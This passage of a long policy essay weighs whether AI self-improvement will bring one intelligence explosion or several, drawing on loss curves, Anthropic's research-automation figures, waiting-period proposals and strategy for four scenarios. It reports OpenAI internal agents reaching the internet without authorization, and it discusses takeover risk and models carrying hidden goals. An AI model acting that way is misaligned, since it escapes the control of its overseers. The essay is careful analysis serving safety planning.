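where N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text and p<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely options.

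OpenAI tested 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability of the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

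The "seven times as fast" figure measures something narrower than METR's factor of two at Anthropic. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 have about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. Loss doesn't reflect the gains from that stage, so it makes progress from 2023 to 2025 look slower than it was and may exaggerate the change in 2026.

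Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), also by Mowshowitz, notes that OpenAI changed, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, how it divides text into tokens, and that its figures may not correct for this. The code sample is also small, and Ord worries that the bend in the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that it is but considers it possible.

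The steep fall may also have a mundane explanation. OpenAI's pretraining had stalled for about two years before the spring of 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud as two years of research arriving at once. *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong (gw, 2026) argues from this that the fall may reflect a backlog of ordinary human work, plus computing power that OpenAI had not yet put to use. If so, the fall should slow once the backlog is gone. Faster progress through 2027 would be hard to explain this way.

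The ECI and METR's capability index show no matching break in OpenAI's progress. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis, published on December 5, that models differ in how well they use extra output when working on a problem. If so, better prediction may not immediately lead to better performance.

Loss may also become a worse measure if companies agree to limit it, as Pachocki proposes. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in response and discussed the drawbacks of such a limit. One drawback is that companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. Capabilities could then keep rising while loss stayed the same, and people would learn little about those capabilities from a forecast of loss.

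### What "Claude leads 26%" means

Anthropic also estimated how much of its research AI does, using a method described in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did the tasks in each category, and a separate Claude evaluator rated each category on Epoch AI's six-step scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

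Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

The obvious weakness is that Claude rated Claude's contribution. The ratings also have sharp boundaries. If AI's contribution to many tasks rose slightly and moved them from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time, the headline figure would jump even though AI's ability had not.

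No one can convert the 26% into a research speedup either. If the tasks Claude leads once took 26% of research hours and now took none, and AI did not help with the rest, research would go 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. But AI also helps with most of the other tasks, and people still have to supervise the ones Claude leads.

Counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that code per engineer had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argued from the same number that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if the new code was as good as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed.

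### Naam's and Lambert's doubts

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but he argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If that means each gain must cause another of the same size (k = 1), as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a reactor, the present loop has a k of 0.1 to 0.2. An initial improvement of 10% would then lead to a further improvement of 1% to 2%, then smaller ones, for a total of 11% to 12.5%.

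Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's report and OpenAI's loss data have since made that hard to maintain. His estimate of k, the strength of the loop, could still be right, because AI could double the speed of research once without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. But k should rise as AI takes over more of the work, so an estimate based on past data may be too low by the time it matters.

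No one seems to have published a detailed rebuttal of Naam or Lambert. Noah Smith, who ran Naam's essay on his blog after a long private debate with him, called himself agnostic. He thought the dispute might matter little in practice, since ordinary progress would make the AI of 2040 look godlike anyway. That is reasonable if the question is how capable AI will be in 2040, but a government with two years to prepare needs to know how soon AI will reach that level.

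The AI researcher Nathan Lambert made a more qualitative case six months earlier in *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026). He argues that an explosion requires models to be able to keep improving themselves, each generation to bring larger gains than the last, and the process not to lose efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three. AI agents are good at optimizing a single number, such as the loss on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. In his experience, over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is getting the last 1% to 3% of performance without damaging the model elsewhere.

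METR's capability update in November gives Lambert some support. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The gap between OpenAI's falling loss and its steadier capability scores also looks like the friction Lambert described. But when METR's researchers looked for bottlenecks inside a leading company, they saw nothing that would stop the acceleration within a year.

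Lambert predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect. No one can score this prediction until he names a measure. A straight line on the ECI can coincide with exponential growth in the length of tasks AI completes, so he and his opponents could both claim to be right.

### Three years of rising growth

Growth rates have risen in other data too. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. The three models below come close to these numbers if we treat the early 2026 rate as growth for the full year.

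| Model | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company grows 2.5-fold a year and a smaller one 10-fold | 3.2 | 4.7 | 7.2 | 9.0 | Approaches 10 |
| The logarithm of the yearly growth factor rises by a third each year | 3.2 | 4.7 | 7.9 | 16 | Keeps rising but is never infinite |
| Hyperbola | 3.2 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 28 | Revenue becomes infinite in early 2029 |

Only the hyperbola has a mathematical singularity, and three data points are too few to distinguish it from the other models. In the first model, each company grows at a constant rate, but the combined growth rate rises toward the faster company's rate as that company's share increases. Todd thinks something like this explains much of the rise, because Anthropic has been growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3- to 4-fold.

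One more year of data would help distinguish between the forecasts, since their predictions for 2027 are far apart. It still couldn't establish a singularity, because 28-fold growth in 2027 would also fit curves that never become infinite.

Growth can also speed up for a reason that can't last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's estimates, says time horizons grew about 3-fold a year before 2024 and about 10-fold a year more recently. It attributes the faster pace to companies using a rapidly growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning. That share can't keep multiplying once it is large, so the post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

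### How long a generation takes

Generation time is more informative than another year of growth rates. A mathematical singularity requires generations to keep getting shorter, so it can't happen if generation time has a lasting minimum. Measuring generation time requires only dates, not a scale of intelligence. Ord calls it a neglected parameter in his paper for Forethought, and none of the three measurements above includes it.

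Release dates are a poor measure of how quickly AI models help build their successors, because a company can release several models that share one pretraining run and differ only in later training. On Epoch AI's list, the gaps between OpenAI's record-setting models from October 2025 to March 2026 were 65, 56 and 28 days, but these shrinking gaps don't necessarily mean that each model is helping to build the next one faster. A better measure would be the time from when researchers begin using a new model to when they begin using a successor that it helped to build.

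The LessWrong user gw puts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. If those figures are right, training already takes up most of the time between generations. If each generation doubles capability, six months per generation means 4-fold growth a year. If AI did all the design work instantly but training still took three months, capability would grow 16-fold a year. For faster growth, AI would have to shorten the training run or make each generation's gain larger.

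### What each picture predicts

The classic picture has a single explosion that leaves one system far ahead. The rival picture has bursts of progress with steady periods between them, and several leading systems that stay close together. Both predict that Claude will lead a growing share of Anthropic's research and that loss will keep falling, so neither trend helps to choose between them. These observations would:

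| What to watch | One explosion, one leader | Several bursts, several leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace, now about twice its old rate | Reaches four times or more, with no new training method to explain it | Stays near twice the old rate until someone finds a new method |
| Tasks that need judgment, such as designing useful tests | AI improves quickly once it does most of the research | AI stays weak for years while checkable tasks keep improving |
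| Time from one generation to the next | Falls well below three months | Stays near the length of a training run |
| Lead of the top company over the next | Grows beyond 180 days and keeps growing | Stays within weeks or a few months, and the leader often changes |

The first three rows concern an intelligence explosion and the last concerns whether one system will dominate, so the classic picture could turn out to be only partly right. If Anthropic's pace quadrupled and OpenAI and Google were never more than two months behind, it would be right about the explosion but wrong about a single superintelligence. The reverse would be true if one company's lead grew to a year while everyone's rate of progress stayed flat. The last row can track only released models, so it could miss a leader that kept its best system private.

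## What each picture implies for strategy

Whether there will be one intelligence explosion or several is a separate question from whether there will be one leading system or several, so there are four cases to prepare for. Preparing for the wrong one could do harm as well as waste effort. The table gives the most important job in each case.

| | One leading system | Several leading systems |
|---|---|---|
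| One explosion | Get alignment right the first time | Manage competition among the systems |
| Several explosions | Keep one actor from taking control | Adapt repeatedly |

Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intended. It matters in every case, but most when one intelligence explosion produces one leader, because soon nobody may be strong enough to correct that system. Developers can practice on weaker models, but what they learn may not carry over, because a model that people can still shut down has reasons to behave well that a much more powerful one would lack.

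If one intelligence explosion improves several systems together, a flaw in one of them is less likely to determine the whole outcome. But the systems or their owners could fight, or skip safety work to avoid falling behind. They would need to agree on rules in advance, because a few months of very rapid progress would leave little time to negotiate.

If there are several explosions and one leader, people can use the calm periods between explosions to study and repair the leading system. But its owner can also use them to buy up rivals and make the government dependent on its AI. By the time the next explosion starts, it may be too late to remove that owner from power.

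If there are several explosions and several leaders, safeguards go out of date. A test that catches dangerous models after the first explosion may be useless after the second, so institutions have to be good at replacing their own rules.

### Stopping, waiting or building institutions

Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly worried about the top left cell. In their 2025 book, they want governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere, because there may be no second try if the first one has the wrong goals. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares helped to write, predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. It also predicts that AI will pass through the human level quickly, as it did in the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against any professional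 to never losing one to the strongest.

Go is good evidence about speed but weak evidence about whether people get a second try, because the makers of a bad Go program can train another. The argument that people get only one try depends on a system that can prevent them from correcting it. Today's systems can't reliably do that. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents reached the internet without authorization in the Hugging Face incident, and that OpenAI has since paused training of its most capable models. People got a second try there, but that doesn't show they would get one with a far more capable system.

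Stan's title comes from a September paper by the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, whose authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity. They warn that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close". 董 explains the calculation behind this warning in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. Past data from three areas of AI research put the returns to research effort at about 1.2 to 1.9, above the threshold of 1 for accelerating progress. If AI did all the research and returns stayed that high, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

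At that pace, a regulator who spent six months hiring inspectors would miss five years of progress. But the figures are central estimates, and the wide range for linear-programming software shows how uncertain such estimates can be. The warning also applies to both columns of the table. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper, says an explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones, and that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict.

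Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He instead proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could make the period much longer.

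A waiting period sets a legal minimum for generation time, which rules out a mathematical singularity as long as everyone obeys it. It slows growth most when generations are shortest. The table shows how much capability would grow in a year if each generation doubled it and the wait added its full length to each generation.

| Generation time without a wait | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
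|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 4-fold | 3.6-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Three months | 16-fold | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| One month | 4,096-fold | about 300-fold | 8-fold |

These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because researchers can keep working with the older model during the wait. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. For the 14-day wait that Anthropic is experimenting with, he estimates delays of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

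Lifland welcomes the idea but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is far shorter, so the United States would probably need China's agreement. Lifland would pause AI research first, to buy time and show China that the offer is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind in December, so a 90-day wait that China didn't match could use up the whole gap.

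Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good reason to let someone else decide how long to wait, but not to abandon the wait. In Amodei's "Race to the Top", Anthropic adopts safer practices and its rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this also encourages rivals to race toward superintelligence. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Amodei's strategy also needs rivals who can keep up, so it suits the right-hand column better than the left.

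Evans and his coauthors want to plan for the right-hand column. They argue that fear of a "monolithic singularity" leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist". They compare today's usual method of alignment, in which people rate a model's answers, to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They would rather build institutions with fixed roles, like a court, which works because everyone knows what a judge and a jury do, whoever holds those roles. For example, a labor department's AI could check a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI could check the risk assessments of an AI in the executive branch.

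Using AI systems to audit other AI systems is a sensible plan if the auditors are about as capable as the systems they audit and don't share their flaws. It offers little protection against a system that outclasses every auditor. Such a system may never exist, but that is a weak reason not to prepare for it, just as homeowners buy fire insurance even though most houses never burn down.

### What people can leave to later AI

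MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the "all or nothing" view, in which alignment decides everything and people could leave most other problems to a well-aligned superintelligence if one is coming soon. They argue that some problems arise before the helpful AI does, and that some opportunities to solve a problem close early. An engineered pandemic could come before AI that is able to stop it. And whoever controls the first superintelligence may never ask it how to share power, even if it would give an excellent answer.

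Their argument suggests that a problem can wait if waiting leaves the good solutions available. For example, the decision about how to divide the resources of other solar systems can wait if nobody can reach them yet and nobody gains a permanent claim in the meantime. But if the first country to launch a probe would keep whatever the probe reaches, countries should agree on a rule before anyone knows which country that will be.

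How much people can defer also depends on the number of explosions. If there are several, people can use the AI from one to prepare for the next, so they can defer more. A single explosion would bring helpful AI sooner, but the opportunities might close within the same few months.

### From "no unique singularity" to "less danger"

AI will not necessarily be less dangerous if there is no single decisive event and no single winner, although both conditions can help. Pauses give people time to learn from mistakes, and rival systems may prevent one another from taking over.

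The argument that levels of intelligence are relative is not reassuring, because a machine that can design a deadly virus is equally dangerous however its intelligence is ranked.

Several explosions also give people several chances to fail. Suppose each has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in three explosions is 27%. If people learn enough from each explosion to halve the risk of the next, the total is still about 17%. One uninterrupted explosion that made the same total progress might be riskier, because nobody would have time to learn, but we can't tell that from the number of explosions alone.

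Having more systems can also raise the risk. If ten companies each have an independent 2% chance of releasing a model that helps someone start a pandemic, the chance that at least one does is about 18%, and the other companies can't undo the harm by being careful. Having rival systems helps more against a takeover, since they may block one another, but it doesn't help if they all have the same hidden goal.

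People might lose control even without an intelligence explosion. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) discusses a scenario by Kulveit and colleagues in which AI gradually replaces workers, fills the culture with its own content and runs a government that no longer depends on voters. Jedlička thinks such scenarios wrongly assume that people would let disaster happen, and he expects them to organize and resist. He also suggests that expecting a singularity could itself cause upheaval, much as a rumor can start a run on a sound bank.

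Jedlička is probably right that people would resist. But strikes work because employers need workers, and AI could remove that need before most people see the threat. The upheaval he predicts would be dangerous in itself, especially if countries went to war over a technological lead that no country ended up gaining.

Paul Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual change, does not find it reassuring. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

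### From "one explosion" to "only the first system matters"

Even if there is only one intelligence explosion, the first superintelligence may not be the only one that matters. A safety researcher who assumes it is might ignore every other system, and a government might try to build the first one whatever the risk. These strategies would make sense if the first system immediately gained a decisive advantage and kept it, but one explosion doesn't guarantee that.

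The project that takes off first may stall first if its chips or learning method have a lower limit than a rival's. It would then fall behind, unless it had already used its lead to stop the rival. A spy could also copy the first system's weights, which would quickly create a second system equal to the first.

Systems that come before the first superintelligence also matter, because they help to build it. An ordinary research model with a hidden goal might pass that goal on to its successors, so a developer who waits until the final system to start checking may be too late. People could also go to war over a decisive lead before any system has one.

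Even if the first system wins and does exactly what its owner wants, the owner might use it to seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse include this kind of human takeover among their challenges. They also ask what rights digital beings should have, which a perfectly obedient superintelligence wouldn't settle unless its owner asked it to.

### Whether the explosion should decide policy

In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether AI will soon improve itself explosively and whether to slow it down. He has come to doubt that this is the right discussion.

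The debate he summarizes is unsettled. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to master AI research suddenly, as it did mathematics, because both fields let a system check its answers and practice thousands of times.

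Smith's doubt is reasonable to the extent that many dangers depend on what AI can do, not on how it gained that ability. A pandemic would be just as severe whether the AI that designed the virus took two years to develop or fifteen. But the speed matters for choosing a response. A country that needs five years to expand its vaccine factories can protect itself that way against a danger that arrives in 2036, but needs another plan for one that arrives in 2028.

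More data may not resolve the question in time. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, warns that experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so they may interpret the same new evidence differently. An intelligence explosion may therefore be hard to detect in advance or rule out. That is a good reason to begin with measures that don't depend on the answer.

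### Measures for all four cases

Outside access to AI companies is the clearest example. Amodei, Lifland and the Cambridge paper all support placing independent evaluators inside these companies. The Cambridge paper also recommends that companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, how they divide their research spending and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions. Such reports might not settle the argument about intelligence explosions, but they could reveal that one company was pulling ahead with an unreleased model.

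*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also recommends that companies put safeguards in place before they hand over their research to AI, and that they monitor for early signs of an explosion. The Cambridge authors suggest running AI research on isolated networks and making sure people can shut down dangerous experiments. If there is only one explosion, the time before the handover may be the only chance to install these controls. If there are several, the same controls limit the damage from early mistakes.

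Governments can prepare emergency plans for cyberattacks, pandemics and mass unemployment that would be useful whether one AI system or many caused the problem. The Cambridge paper also recommends giving citizens, courts and legislatures the means to detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI. This would make it harder for one actor to take control, and would be useful even if no one tried to.

Some preparations are useful mainly because they keep other choices open. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a strategy by RAND, an American research institute. Because it is uncertain whether one actor could gain a decisive advantage, or whether countries could agree to hold back, RAND advises the United States to spend money now on being able to respond either way. For example, tools for verifying an agreement take time to develop, and without them two countries that both wanted to slow down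 might be unable to trust each other.

### Measures that help in one case and harm in another

Other measures are a gamble on which case turns out to be real.

| Measure | Where it helps | Where it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Merge the leading projects into one | One explosion, several systems: it ends the race | Several explosions: it gives one actor years to entrench itself |
| Publish the weights of the best models | One leading system: others can catch up | Several systems: nobody can recall a dangerous model |
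| Have the leader pause alone | One leading system with a long lead: there is more time for alignment | Several close systems: a less careful rival may take over the lead |
| Race to be first | One explosion, one leading system: a careful winner keeps out a careless one | Several systems: everyone has less time for safety, and nobody wins for good |

Even the entries under "helps" depend on further conditions. Racing, for example, helps only if the winner has solved alignment, which is harder to do in a hurry.

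Deterrence is also risky. Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* discusses Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal modeled on nuclear deterrence that aims to keep countries from building superintelligence. It might work if a few governments ran large, visible projects that took years, since each could threaten to sabotage the others' data centers. It would fail if an intelligence explosion finished before anyone noticed it, or if thousands of groups had the model weights. It could also start the war it was supposed to prevent, because a country that wrongly believed a rival was about to win would have a reason to attack.

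A temporary halt can also backfire if chips keep accumulating, which is one of the objections to slowing down that Clark reports. Suppose governments forbid larger training runs for two years, and the computing power that companies can afford quadruples in the meantime. When the ban ends, every company can immediately train a model with four times as much computing power. Gains that would have come in several steps then arrive together, which might help cause the explosion that the halt was meant to prevent. Governments could reduce this risk by limiting chips as well as training and by lifting the ban in stages. Chips are also easier to control than algorithms, because companies can copy each other's ideas but can't use the same chip at the same time.
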